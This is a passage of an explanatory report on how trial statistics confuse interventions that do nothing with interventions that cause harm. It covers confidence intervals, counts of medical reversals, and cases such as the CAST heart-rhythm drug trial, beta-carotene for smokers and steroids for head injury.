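# Null results and true sign reversals: telling interventions that fail from interventions that harm

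## What a trial can show about an intervention

An intervention is something people do to change an outcome, such as giving a drug, running a school programme or sending extra police patrols to a street. People adopt interventions because they expect them to help, but an intervention may make no difference, wasting money and time, or it may leave people worse off than they would have been without it. People say "it failed" or "it didn't work" in both cases. The usual statistics do not always distinguish the two either, so a trial of a harmful intervention can easily end with the same result as a trial of a useless one.

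The effect of an intervention is defined relative to an alternative, called the comparator, which may be no treatment, a placebo (a dummy treatment), or an older or cheaper practice. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), guidance from the US drug regulator, defines a treatment effect as the difference between what happens to people under treatment and what would have happened to the same people with no treatment or a different one. Below, a positive effect always means benefit and a negative effect always means harm, even when the benefit is a decrease, as with deaths.

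Researchers cannot observe the same person both taking a treatment and going without it at the same time, so in a randomised trial they compare groups of people. They assign people at random to the intervention or the comparator, which makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the intervention is the likely reason. The most common design has two groups studied side by side, according to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current reporting standard for randomised trials.

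### A small trial with invented numbers

Suppose a school district wants to know whether an after-school reading programme raises reading scores. It recruits 100 pupils, and a computer assigns 50 to the programme and leaves 50 to carry on as before. At the end of the year they all sit a test. Pupils' scores on this test have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. The programme group averages 51 and the other group 50.

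The difference of +1 point is an estimate of the true effect. The true effect is the average difference the programme makes, and it can't be observed directly. A different random assignment of the same pupils would have produced a different estimate. The standard error measures how far estimates typically scatter around the true effect from one assignment to the next. Here it is the square root of (10²/50 + 10²/50), which is 2 points.

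The district can use the standard error to calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −2.9 to +4.9 points. Over a great many valid trials, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common mistakes, including the belief that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. For a single trial, the safer reading is that effects inside the interval fit the data better than effects outside it, provided the trial ran as planned and nobody picked the analysis after seeing the numbers.

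Statistical significance reduces all this to a yes or no. The P value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero and every other assumption held. For the reading trial, it is 0.62. By convention, a result is significant when P is 0.05 or less, which here is equivalent to the confidence interval excluding zero. The district's interval includes zero, so its trial has a null result.

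Whether a trial is judged a success or a failure depends on its size as much as on the intervention. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of 3. With a standard error of 2 the P value is 0.13, and with a standard error of 1 it is 0.003. The first trial would be judged a failure and the second a success, despite the identical estimates.

Power is the probability that a trial detects a true effect of a given size. Suppose the district decides that 2 points is the smallest change that matters. If the programme truly raises scores by that much, a trial of 100 pupils has about a 17% chance of a significant result. With 1,600 pupils, the standard error falls to 0.5 and the power rises to 98%. Real trials can have as little power as the smaller one. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a comparison of two treatments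 for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators reported a calculation that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

### Nine combinations of truth and result

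The true effect can be beneficial, about zero or harmful, and the trial result can be significantly better, null or significantly worse, which gives nine combinations. The percentages below are the chances of each result in the 100-pupil trial if the programme truly adds 2 points, does nothing, or takes 2 points away.

| True effect | Result significantly better | Null result | Result significantly worse |
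|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit** (+2 points) | Detected benefit (17%) | Missed benefit (83%) | Sign error (0.2%) |
| **About zero** (0 points) | False benefit (2.5%) | Correct null (95%) | False harm (2.5%) |
| **Harm** (−2 points) | Sign error (0.2%) | Missed harm (83%) | Detected harm (17%) |

A sign error is a significant estimate in the opposite direction to the true effect. Significant results in the middle row are called "false", but in a very large trial they may reflect a real effect that is too small to matter.

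Three easily confused terms refer to different parts of this table. A *null result* is any result in the middle column, whatever the true effect. A *harmful result* is any result in the right-hand column, where the trial estimate is significant in the harmful direction. A *true sign reversal* belongs to the bottom row. It is an intervention that people expected to help but whose true effect is harmful, even if every trial of it comes out null. In the example, a trial of a programme that lowers pupils' scores by 2 points would produce a null result five times in six.

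The percentages in the table show how likely each trial result is for a given true effect. A reader of trial reports knows the result and has to infer the true effect, which also requires some idea of how often similar interventions help or harm.

A reader can check how much a null result rules out. An *informative null* is precise enough to exclude any benefit or harm large enough to matter. The district's interval of −2.9 to +4.9 contains both a 2-point gain and a 2-point loss, so it is uninformative by the district's own standard. If the trial had enrolled 1,600 pupils and found a difference of +0.5, the interval would have run from −0.5 to +1.5 and excluded both. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) separate effects that are present and meaningful, present but negligible, or unresolved by the data. They recommend equivalence tests, which check whether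 an effect lies within a range too small to matter. Someone has to choose that range, and a parent might care about a single point. By that standard, even the larger trial would not rule out a worthwhile gain.

People commonly say "it did not work" about any result in the middle or right-hand column, which together make up six of the nine cells. In two of those six, the intervention truly helps. Altman and Bland recall the case of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five of 24 trials had reached significance, but taken together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment's value because most of the individual trials had seemed to show nothing. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five nonsignificant trials, each with a P value of 0.10, give a P value of 0.01 when combined.

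Specialists, too, sometimes confuse a trial's statistical result with the truth about the intervention. In *Promoting Learning from Null or Negative Results in Prevention Science Trials*, Axford, Berry and colleagues (2020) correctly define a null effect trial by the outcome of the statistical test, and distinguish it from a negative effect trial, which finds harm on the main outcome. Yet their abstract glosses "null" as "ineffective", which is a claim about whether the intervention works. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (2026), a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these statistics are widespread even among people with advanced training.

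### Worse than what, and on which outcome

Whether an effect counts as benefit or harm depends on the comparator. *Beta-blockers for hypertension*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, compared beta-blockers, an old class of blood-pressure drugs, with placebo and with another class, calcium-channel blockers. It reports risk ratios, which are the risk in the beta-blocker group divided by the risk in the other group, so a ratio below 1 favours beta-blockers. For stroke, the ratio was significantly below 1 against placebo (0.80, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.96) but significantly above 1 against calcium-channel blockers (1.24, 95% interval 1.11 to 1.40).

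Beta-blockers can prevent strokes compared with no treatment and still prevent fewer than calcium-channel blockers do. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 untreated patients would have a stroke. Taking both ratios at face value, the figure would be 40 on a beta-blocker and about 32 on a calcium-channel blocker. This is only an illustration, because the ratios come from different trials with different patients. Cochrane also rated the placebo evidence as low-certainty, and three-quarters of the patients on beta-blockers were taking a single drug, atenolol. Switching a patient from a calcium-channel blocker to a beta-blocker does harm, but prescribing a beta-blocker probably does some good when the only alternative is no treatment.

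The comparison between drugs still matters a lot in practice. Shantsila, Beevers and Lip (2024), in *For Debate*, point to two large trials in which patients on beta-blockers had 25–30% more strokes than patients on newer drugs, and object that the 2023 European guidelines still defend the older class. This difference does not show that beta-blockers cause strokes, but a summary that leaves out the comparator implies that they do. The comparator is also part of the definition of *medical reversal*, the term Vinay Prasad and colleagues use for an established practice found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care.

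The sign can also change with the outcome. The same Cochrane review found fewer strokes than with placebo, but no clear difference in coronary heart disease (0.93, interval 0.81 to 1.07) or in deaths from all causes (0.99, interval 0.88 to 1.11). Even the result on deaths doesn't establish that the effect is zero. Its interval includes about a tenth fewer deaths and about a tenth more, and most people would care about either.

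CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's clearinghouse of evidence on crime programmes, gives an Australian police body-worn video scheme three different ratings, depending on the outcome. It rates the scheme Effective for increasing field interviews, Ineffective for increasing convictions or reducing assaults on officers, and as having Negative Effects on police use of force and citizen complaints. Treating more field interviews as a benefit is itself a judgement, which the people the police stop may not share.

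An intervention does *net harm* when its losses outweigh its gains across all outcomes, side effects and costs. *Estimating Certainty and Magnitude of Net Benefit*, which describes how a US expert panel on preventive care weighs evidence, defines the opposite, net benefit, as benefits minus harms. An intervention can do net harm without changing its main outcome. If the reading programme leaves reading scores unchanged but takes an hour a week from mathematics, and mathematics scores drop, the trial's headline result is null even though the pupils are worse off.

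### What a funder hears

Funders and officials usually see a label rather than a confidence interval, and some labels don't distinguish interventions that fail from interventions that harm. In July 2024, CrimeSolutions used a single "No Effects" rating for programmes unlikely to achieve their aim, with a warning that they might have negative outcomes. It has since begun rating programmes outcome by outcome, with separate categories for Ineffective and Negative Effects. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) still combines the two. In its *Grade Definitions*, grade D covers both services with no net benefit and services whose harms outweigh their benefits. The USPSTF does have a separate grade, I, for insufficient evidence, which keeps an uninformative null from being mistaken for a correct one.

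Programmes that may have helped could also get CrimeSolutions' old "No Effects" rating. The Trace (2021) reported that young participants in One Summer Plus, a jobs programme, had 43% fewer arrests for violent crime than a control group. CrimeSolutions rated the programme "no effects", and officials explained that parts of the study had missed its threshold for statistical significance. Ceasefire Detroit, a programme against gun violence, got the same rating because evaluators found no significant differences in weapons arrests or shootings, according to the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA). Neither rating is enough to tell whether the programme was useless, helpful or harmful.

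After a Cochrane review in January 2023, many commentators announced that masks do not work against respiratory viruses. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023) called that reading inaccurate. The review had examined efforts to *promote* mask wearing, and the results were inconclusive. In the most heavily weighted community trial, only 42.3% of people encouraged to wear masks did so, compared with 13.3% of the comparison group. Critics replied that medicine generally abandons an intervention after repeated trials fail to show a benefit. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to pay for, but an inconclusive result is still not evidence of zero effect.

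Axford and colleagues say that commissioners can respond to a disappointing trial by continuing the intervention, stopping it, or adapting it and testing it again. In one British city, schools kept a programme of social and emotional learning for three more years after a null trial, partly because coaches, teachers and students liked it. That decision is easy to defend if the programme was cheap and its true effect was zero, but if it was doing harm that the trial didn't detect, its popularity helped prolong that harm.

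A funder who hears that an intervention "failed" needs to know whether the trial missed a benefit, missed a harm, or tested something that has no effect. If the school district's reading programme works, cancelling it would deprive each future pupil of a 2-point gain. If it does nothing, cancelling it saves money. If it does harm, each further year harms another group of pupils. The 100-pupil trial's estimate was +1, with an interval from −2.9 to +4.9, which is compatible with all three possibilities.

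## What published counts of reversals include

Researchers count medical reversals by reading hundreds of trial reports and deciding whether each practice beat its comparator. They summarize the results in a single figure, such as 396 reversals or 40% of tested practices. The best-known counts include both practices that made no difference and practices that made patients worse. They can also include practices whose trials were too small to be conclusive.

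### How 3,017 trials became 396 reversals

The largest count comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They reviewed original research in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) from 2011 to 2017. Of 7,036 articles, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice, which could be a drug, an operation, a device, a screening test or a way of organising care.

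The researchers removed 1,373 trials of novel practices, which doctors used only inside trials, leaving 1,644 trials of established practices. They then removed 1,229 trials with positive or inconclusive results, which left 415 tentative reversals. They looked for a systematic review of each practice (a study that brings together the trials on one question) and dropped 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial. The other 396 are the published reversals.

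Whether a practice counts as a reversal depends mostly on the rule for a negative result. A trial was negative if it missed its primary endpoint, the main outcome the intervention was meant to change, or if it measured a hard outcome, such as death or quality of life, and "failed to show statistical superiority" over a prior or lesser standard of care. Both null and harmful results meet that description. If schools were already using the reading programme in the earlier example, it would probably count as a reversal on the basis of its 100-pupil trial, even though the confidence interval included a gain of almost 5 points.

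Herrera-Perez and colleagues classified trials as "inconclusive" if they stopped early for reasons other than futility or side effects, or if their important outcomes disagreed, such as when a stroke treatment lengthened survival without improving patients' ability to function. They did not classify trials as inconclusive for having wide confidence intervals.

Cost affected the classification only when a trial compared two established practices. The more expensive practice then had to show a benefit over the cheaper one to count as positive. An expensive drug that works as well as a cheap one is therefore counted as a reversal, although it may do patients a great deal of good compared with no treatment.

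None of these steps separates "no better" from "worse". The journal's referees raised the question of harm, and in their published reply Herrera-Perez and colleagues wrote that they had found some interventions "harmful in a statistically significant way". They coded those trials as negative, like the rest, because the trials had not met their primary endpoints. The referees also asked how large the reversals were, and whether they were marginal or decisive. The team answered that their work was descriptive, and added data on who had funded the trials. Recording the direction of each result would have added little to the project's 7,000 person-hours and made the list far more useful for estimating harm.

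The search for systematic reviews gives some protection against missed benefits, but only for part of the list. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive on 109, and the researchers found no review for the other 78. Even when a reversal was confirmed, the practice may be useless or harmful, because a review counted as confirmation if it found the practice ineffective.

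### One count, several percentages

Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that the 396 reversals are 13% of the randomised trials. But 1,373 of those trials tested novel practices, so they could not have produced a reversal whatever their results. The reversals are 24% of the 1,644 trials that could have produced one.

The older and more widely quoted figure of 40% uses the narrower denominator, counting only articles that tested an established practice. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the NEJM from 2001 to 2010. Of 1,344 articles on a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. The review classed 146 of these as reversals, 138 as reaffirmations (the practice beat a lesser standard) and 79 as inconclusive.

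| Count | Reversals | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 7,036 original articles | 6% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 3,017 randomised trials | 13% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 1,644 trials of established practices | 24% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 1,344 articles on a practice | 11% |
| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 363 articles on established practices | 40% |
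| Prasad and colleagues | 146 | 284 articles with a clear verdict | 51% |

The choice of denominator can change which count looks worse. Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe their 13% as slightly higher than the earlier result from a single journal, which was 11% on the comparable basis. Among established practices alone, their share is much lower, at 24% against the earlier 40%.

Part of the explanation may be that the teams defined "established" differently. In the 2013 count, 27% of the articles on a practice tested an established one, compared with 54% of the trials in the 2019 count. The journals, years and study designs also differ, but Herrera-Perez and colleagues say their definition may be broad. They counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if they could show it was used outside trials, however rarely. A broad definition includes more trials of practices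 that doctors have only begun to adopt, and nobody knows whether those practices fail more or less often than old ones.

Qureshi (2017), in *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis at Western University in Canada, tried to reproduce the 2013 count on NEJM trials from 2000 to 2016. Two readers separately judged whether each practice was new or established. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even readers who shared a protocol often disagreed about which trials belonged in the denominator. Of the 611 trials in the final sample, 331 (54%) were reversals. The fairer comparison is with the 51% in the table, not the 40%, because Qureshi sorted every trial as either a reversal or a reaffirmation, with no inconclusive group. The share falls to 46% without the 52 practices that turned out *better* than doctors had believed. Qureshi also recorded harm separately,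 and that breakdown belongs with the other tallies of harm.

The thesis also reports that 42% of the 611 trials either had a smaller sample than the investigators' own power calculation required or reported no required size. Only 34% of the reversals had a statistically significant primary outcome. Most of these reversals therefore rest on null results, some of them from trials that were too small by the investigators' own calculations.

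None of these percentages describes medicine as a whole, though people have used them that way. In the publisher's press release, which Medical Xpress carried as *Researchers identify 146 contemporary medical practices offering no net benefits* (2013), Prasad applied the 40% to "current medical practice". Prasad and Cifu (2013), in *The reversal of cardiology practices*, wrote that 46% of medical practices may be in error. According to Qureshi, the 46% was the share of reversals among tests of established practices in one journal in 2009. Researchers don't choose practices to test at random. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, recommend starting with those that have the weakest evidence and well-documented harms. To the extent that researchers already do this, the failure rate will be higher among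 tested practices than among practices in general.

A count from family medicine arrived at only 9%, but it measured how often trial findings failed to hold up. The researchers took 408 trials from 2002 to 2005 that an information service had selected for doctors as valid and relevant to patients. They compared each trial's finding with a summary of the evidence in 2019 and judged that 35 had not held up. In 18 of these, a treatment that had looked better than its comparator no longer did, and in the other 17, a treatment that had looked no better turned out to be superior. For example, a trial of 184 children had found that a steroid made no important difference to how soon a sore throat stopped hurting. When reviewers later pooled eight trials with 369 children, relief came about six hours earlier with steroids.

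Only the 18 findings that went from positive to negative, or 4% of the 408, resemble what Prasad and colleagues call a reversal. The researchers also counted a finding as "not reversed" if there was no new evidence on it. The 9% is the share of selected trial results that later evidence overturned in either direction, while the 40% is the share of tested practices that failed to beat a lesser one, so both could be correct.

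### Twenty of the 396 reversals, sorted

Herrera-Perez and colleagues summarise 20 of their reversals in a table, with enough figures to sort them. This report sorts them by the main result in each summary. The first row contains trials whose main result did not differ significantly from the comparator, and the second contains those whose main result was significantly worse. The third contains trials that would be in the first, except that their summaries also report significantly more complications or a clear excess of adverse events. The last contains two trials with several important outcomes that did not agree.

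| Result | Trials | Practices |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 12 | Vitamin A for newborns; antidepressants in Alzheimer's disease; mammography from age 40; chemotherapy through the liver artery; a sleeping pill; gloves and gowns for all contact in intensive care; hip protectors; nicotine patches in pregnancy; a pessary against premature birth; steroid injections for spinal stenosis; knee surgery for a torn meniscus; beating-heart bypass surgery (first trial) |
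| Worse on the main outcome | 3 | A steroid implant for eye inflammation; wearable devices for weight loss; beating-heart bypass surgery (second trial) |
| Worse only on side effects | 3 | Immediate delivery when the waters break early; compression stockings after a stroke; a heart catheter in heart failure |
| Mixed | 2 | Hormone therapy after the menopause; a mechanical device for chest compressions |

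These 20 were chosen to represent different kinds of practice, medical fields and years, so their proportions can't be applied to the other 376. But they show that the label "reversal" covers very different results. Patients with the eye implant had significantly worse vision after seven years than patients on the older treatment. Spinal injections with a steroid had no significant advantage over injections of anaesthetic alone.

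The practices in the side-effects row probably did net harm. Patients who wore compression stockings had blood clots at almost the same rate as those who did not (10% against 10.5%), but more of them had adverse events (5% against 1%). Three of the 20 practices did harm on the main outcome. Adding the side-effects row brings the count to six, leaving aside the mixed cases.

The twelve practices in the first row may also include some that help and some that harm. The mammography trial followed about 161,000 women and found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer among those invited to yearly screening from about age 40, with a confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. The result narrowly misses statistical significance, but the best estimate is a benefit many women would want, although screening also has harms. In the trial of vitamin A for newborns in Ghana, deaths were 12% more common with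 the supplement than with placebo, with an interval from 5% fewer to 33% more. Both trials count as reversals on the same grounds, although their estimates point in opposite directions.

Some of the evidence also comes from very small trials. The sleeping pill was no better than placebo on most outcomes in a trial with 16 people on the pill and 12 on placebo. Another 18 people in the trial received cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, and slept better than the people on the pill. The pill is in the first row because it is being compared with placebo, and it would belong in the second if it were compared with the therapy.

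Beating-heart bypass surgery, in which surgeons operate without stopping the heart, appears twice among the 396 reversals. In one trial of 2,203 patients, 28% more patients had died after five years than with the conventional operation. In the other, with 4,752 patients, the combined rate of death, stroke, heart attack, kidney failure and repeat procedures was almost identical for the two methods. The trials measured different main outcomes, so both results could be right, but two later meta-analyses that Herrera-Perez and colleagues cite both found higher long-term mortality with the beating-heart method. A reader who had seen only the larger trial would have concluded that the operation made no difference. Because the operation is counted twice, the 396 reversals are trials and must cover fewer distinct practices, even though the paper refers to "396 practices in total".

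### The same category in social policy

In 1987 the American sociologist Peter Rossi proposed an "iron law" that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. An average of zero could mean that social programmes do nothing, which is how people often interpret the law, or that half of them help and the other half do equal harm. Rossi also proposed a "stainless steel law" that the better designed an evaluation is, the more likely it is to find zero impact. If it is right, this second law favours the first reading, because good evaluations of a mixture of helpful and harmful programmes should find both benefits and harms. However, Rossi's laws were half-joking summaries of experience rather than counts of results.

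In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a Washington non-profit, published a review of the randomised trials that the US Education Department's research arm had commissioned since 2002. It reported that 79 of 90 interventions had "weak or no positive effects". That category covers small gains, no change and losses, so it would group a maths curriculum that lowered scores with one that raised them slightly. CrimeSolutions' old "No Effects" rating had the same problem.

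### Is one label enough?

Even the people who popularised the term "medical reversal" have not used it consistently. Prasad and colleagues (2013) described a reversed practice as "no better than a lesser therapy". Two years later, Cifu and Prasad (2015) wrote that researchers had shown such a practice to be "inferior" to a less intensive or less invasive one, which is a much stronger claim. In the 2013 press release, Prasad said of all 146 practices that "they never worked", but the same release gives hormone therapy as an example and describes it as worse than no intervention for preventing heart disease. In the abstract of their cardiology article, Prasad and Cifu write that a famous trial of heart-rhythm drugs showed the drugs "offered no survival benefits", but the article later explains that they had increased deaths.

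One objection to the label is statistical. Some trials that suggest a benefit, like the mammography trial, are treated as null results and end up on a list of things that don't work. It is also odd to call a practice reversed because it is as good as a cheaper one. Its price may be hard to justify, but prices change, and a cheaper alternative doesn't make a drug less effective.

The authors argue that the distinction matters less for their list's purpose, which is to help doctors stop doing things. Prasad and Ioannidis discuss the rule that intensive-care staff wear gloves and gowns for all patient contact, one of the twelve practices in the first row above. After a trial found no significant reduction in the spread of resistant bacteria, a commentator argued that the decision should depend more on the likelihood of harm than on clear evidence of benefit. Prasad and Ioannidis object that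 this keeps an ineffective practice going until somebody proves it dangerous. Meanwhile it costs money and may distract hospitals from more promising measures. One referee of the 2019 paper similarly wanted the advocates of a practice with inconclusive results to have to prove that it is safe and effective.

When a large, precise trial finds no benefit from an expensive or unpleasant practice, it seems right that the hospital should drop it whether the true effect is zero or slightly negative. The argument is weaker when the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. In the glove-and-gown trial, the estimate was 1.7 fewer acquisitions of resistant bacteria per 1,000 patient-days, with an interval from about 6 fewer to 3 more. Whether to drop the precautions then depends on what they cost and how bad an acquisition is, and classifying the result as a reversal provides no information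 about either.

A count built for that decision is a poor source for other questions. John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher known for his work on unreliable findings, wrote the editorial that accompanied the 2013 count and titled it *How Many Contemporary Medical Practices Are Worse Than Doing Nothing or Doing Less?* The count of 146 reversals doesn't show how many practices are worse than doing nothing. Some of the reversed practices were tested against a cheaper or gentler treatment, so even if they did clearly worse, we wouldn't know how they compare with no treatment. The published total also doesn't separate practices that did worse than the alternative from those that showed no difference.

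## Medical cases: treatments without benefit and treatments that caused deaths

In the best-known medical cases, the original trials often show which treatments killed patients and which made no difference. Heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack, beta-carotene pills for smokers and steroids for head injury all raised the risk of death. Stents for stable chest pain and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees fell short of doctors' expectations, without clear signs of harm. Hormone therapy after the menopause doesn't fit either group.

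### Heart-rhythm drugs after a heart attack

Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. They die at about four times the rate of other survivors, according to DeMets and Friedman's *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed these extra beats very well. Regulators approved them for serious rhythm disorders, and in the 1980s doctors increasingly gave such drugs to heart-attack survivors, expecting to prevent deaths. The evidence for this was poor, and a 1983 review of trials of earlier drugs had found no sign that they reduced deaths, according to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*.

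Doctors were relying on a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Extra heartbeats predict death, but perhaps mainly because they are a sign of a damaged heart. A drug can suppress the extra beats without repairing the damage, and it can also affect the heart in ways that nobody is measuring.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) measured deaths. Its investigators first gave every patient one or more drugs and kept only the patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or take a placebo, so the trial tested the drugs in people for whom they seemed to be working. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on encainide or flecainide and 22 among 725 on placebo, over an average of ten months. The risk ratio was 2.5, with a 95% interval from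 1.6 to 4.5, so even the low end is a 60% increase in deaths. The drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 patients who took them.

Doctors could not easily have noticed this in their own patients, because fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in the two groups. The drugs were also associated with more deaths from shock after a new heart attack, which the investigators could not explain.

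The trial's original plan made little provision for harm. It used a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, which can show only whether treated patients do better. A drug that doubles deaths and a drug that does nothing both come out as "not better". DeMets and Friedman explain that the trial used this test because proving harm was not its main aim, and a monitoring board was unlikely to let a trial run long enough to prove it.

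The board that oversaw CAST changed the plan in March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled. It asked for a stricter one-sided level of 0.025 for benefit, which requires the same 1.96 standard errors as an ordinary two-sided test. It also added a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory because it did not want a formula to decide when to stop the trial.

By September 1988 the trial had 1,147 patients, with 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. The board saw the groups labelled only as Drug X and Drug Y, so it did not know whether the treatment was killing patients or saving them. It judged 22 deaths too few to act on and did not ask which group was which. The counts had crossed the trial's statistical boundary for harm, but late reports from the clinics would have changed them to 10 and 22, which did not cross it. The gap kept growing, and in April 1989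 the board recommended stopping both encainide and flecainide, when only 15% of the expected deaths had occurred.

A third drug, moricizine, was doing slightly better than placebo at that point, so the investigators kept testing it. This time they also gave some patients a placebo during the first two weeks. In those two weeks, 17 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo died suddenly. CAST could not have detected such an effect because it had given everyone an active drug during that period.

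Doctors responded quickly to the results, and sales of encainide and flecainide fell by 75%, according to Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*. The number of people the drugs had killed by then is disputed. *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that heart-rhythm drugs, at the peak of their use, caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States. Anderson and colleagues compared drug sales with national death rates from coronary disease between 1982 and 1991. The death rate fell steadily throughout, and they concluded that the data ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

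That conclusion depends on the assumption that deaths would otherwise have fallen in a straight line. But at CAST's rate of excess deaths, even 6,000 a year would require roughly 110,000 patients like those in the trial to be on the drugs all year round. The drugs certainly harmed patients in the trial, but the national toll is uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many similar patients took them.

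### Beta-carotene for smokers

The case for beta-carotene also came from a correlation. People who ate more fruit and vegetables rich in carotenoids, the family of pigments that includes beta-carotene, had less lung cancer. But they may well have differed from other people in many ways besides their carotenoid intake.

The Finnish ATBC trial, reported in *The effect of vitamin E and beta carotene* (1994), tested the two supplements on 29,133 male smokers aged 50 to 69. The researchers randomly assigned the men to beta-carotene, vitamin E, both or a placebo, with about 7,300 in each group, and followed them for five to eight years. Lung cancer was 18% more common (confidence interval 3% to 36%) and deaths from all causes were 8% more common (1% to 16%) among the men who took beta-carotene than among those who did not.

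The same trial produced a null result for vitamin E and lung cancer. Men who took vitamin E had 2% fewer lung cancers than men who did not, with a confidence interval from 14% fewer to 12% more. That rules out a large benefit but not a small one. Men who took vitamin E also had fewer cases of prostate cancer and more deaths from bleeding in the brain.

The American trial CARET gave beta-carotene and vitamin A together to 9,420 people at high risk of lung cancer, mostly smokers and former smokers, and a placebo to 8,894 others. The investigators stopped the trial 21 months early, in January 1996. Lung cancer was 28% more common in the supplement group (4% to 57% more), and deaths were 17% more common (3% to 33% more). CARET alone can't show which of the two ingredients caused the harm, but a Finnish trial had already found more lung cancer among people given beta-carotene without vitamin A.

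The USPSTF's *Evidence Summary* pools four trials with 94,830 people and finds 20% higher odds of lung cancer with beta-carotene (confidence interval 1% to 42%). In *Vitamin, Mineral, and Multivitamin Supplementation to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Cancer* (2022), the USPSTF recommends against both beta-carotene and vitamin E for preventing cancer or cardiovascular disease. Both get a grade D, although only beta-carotene clearly raised the risk of lung cancer in smokers.

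### Steroids for head injury

Doctors gave corticosteroids to patients with head injuries for more than 30 years. The drugs reduce inflammation, and brain swelling after an injury can kill. A 1997 review of the existing trials suggested that steroids lowered the risk of death by one or two percentage points. A benefit of that size would be worthwhile from a cheap drug, but the trials were too small to confirm it, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *International MRC trial finds a routine treatment for head injury* (2004).

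The CRASH trial aimed to recruit 20,000 patients so that it could detect an effect that small. Doctors enrolled only patients for whom they were unsure whether to use steroids. Recruitment stopped early because interim results showed more deaths on the steroid, methylprednisolone. By then, the trial had 5,007 patients on the steroid and 5,001 on placebo (Walling, 2005, *Corticosteroids and Mortality in Patients with Head Trauma*). *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004) reports that 1,052 patients on the steroid (21.1%) and 893 on placebo (17.9%) died within two weeks, a risk ratio of 1.18 (interval 1.09 to 1.27). The trial therefore ruled out any reduction in early deaths, including the one the 1997 review had suggested.

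A trial with 100 patients in each group would have had only about an 8% chance of finding significant harm. The choice of outcome mattered too. After six months, 25.7% of the steroid group and 22.3% of the placebo group had died, still a significant difference. But 38.1% and 36.3% had either died or become severely disabled, a risk ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.10, so CRASH would have been another null result if death or severe disability had been the only outcome.

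Even the investigators' own description makes the finding sound like a null result. Their abstract reports 159 more deaths in the treated group, then concludes that "there is no reduction in mortality" before mentioning the rise in risk. Walling writes that the trial found an association, not a causal relationship, because it had no data on causes of death. This is a mistake, because random assignment justifies attributing the extra deaths to the steroid even if no one knows how it caused them.

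Before the CRASH trial, 64% of US trauma centres in one survey used steroids for serious head injuries. The guideline summarised in Guideline Central's *Management of Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* now says that high-dose methylprednisolone is contraindicated in severe cases, meaning that doctors should not give it. Walling also cites a calculation by Sauerland and Maegele that steroids could have caused more than 10,000 avoidable deaths. At the CRASH rate of about one extra death per 31 patients, 10,000 deaths would require a little over 300,000 treated patients. That number seems plausible for a treatment used worldwide for three decades, but applying the CRASH rate assumes that patients outside the trial responded like those in it.

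### Stents for stable angina

Angina is chest pain that comes on when narrowed arteries can't supply the heart with enough blood. In percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a doctor widens the narrowed artery with a balloon and usually leaves a small mesh tube, called a stent, to hold it open. PCI prevents deaths and heart attacks in patients whose condition has suddenly become unstable. Many doctors expected it to do the same for patients with stable angina, who accounted for about 85% of procedures in the United States by the mid-2000s.

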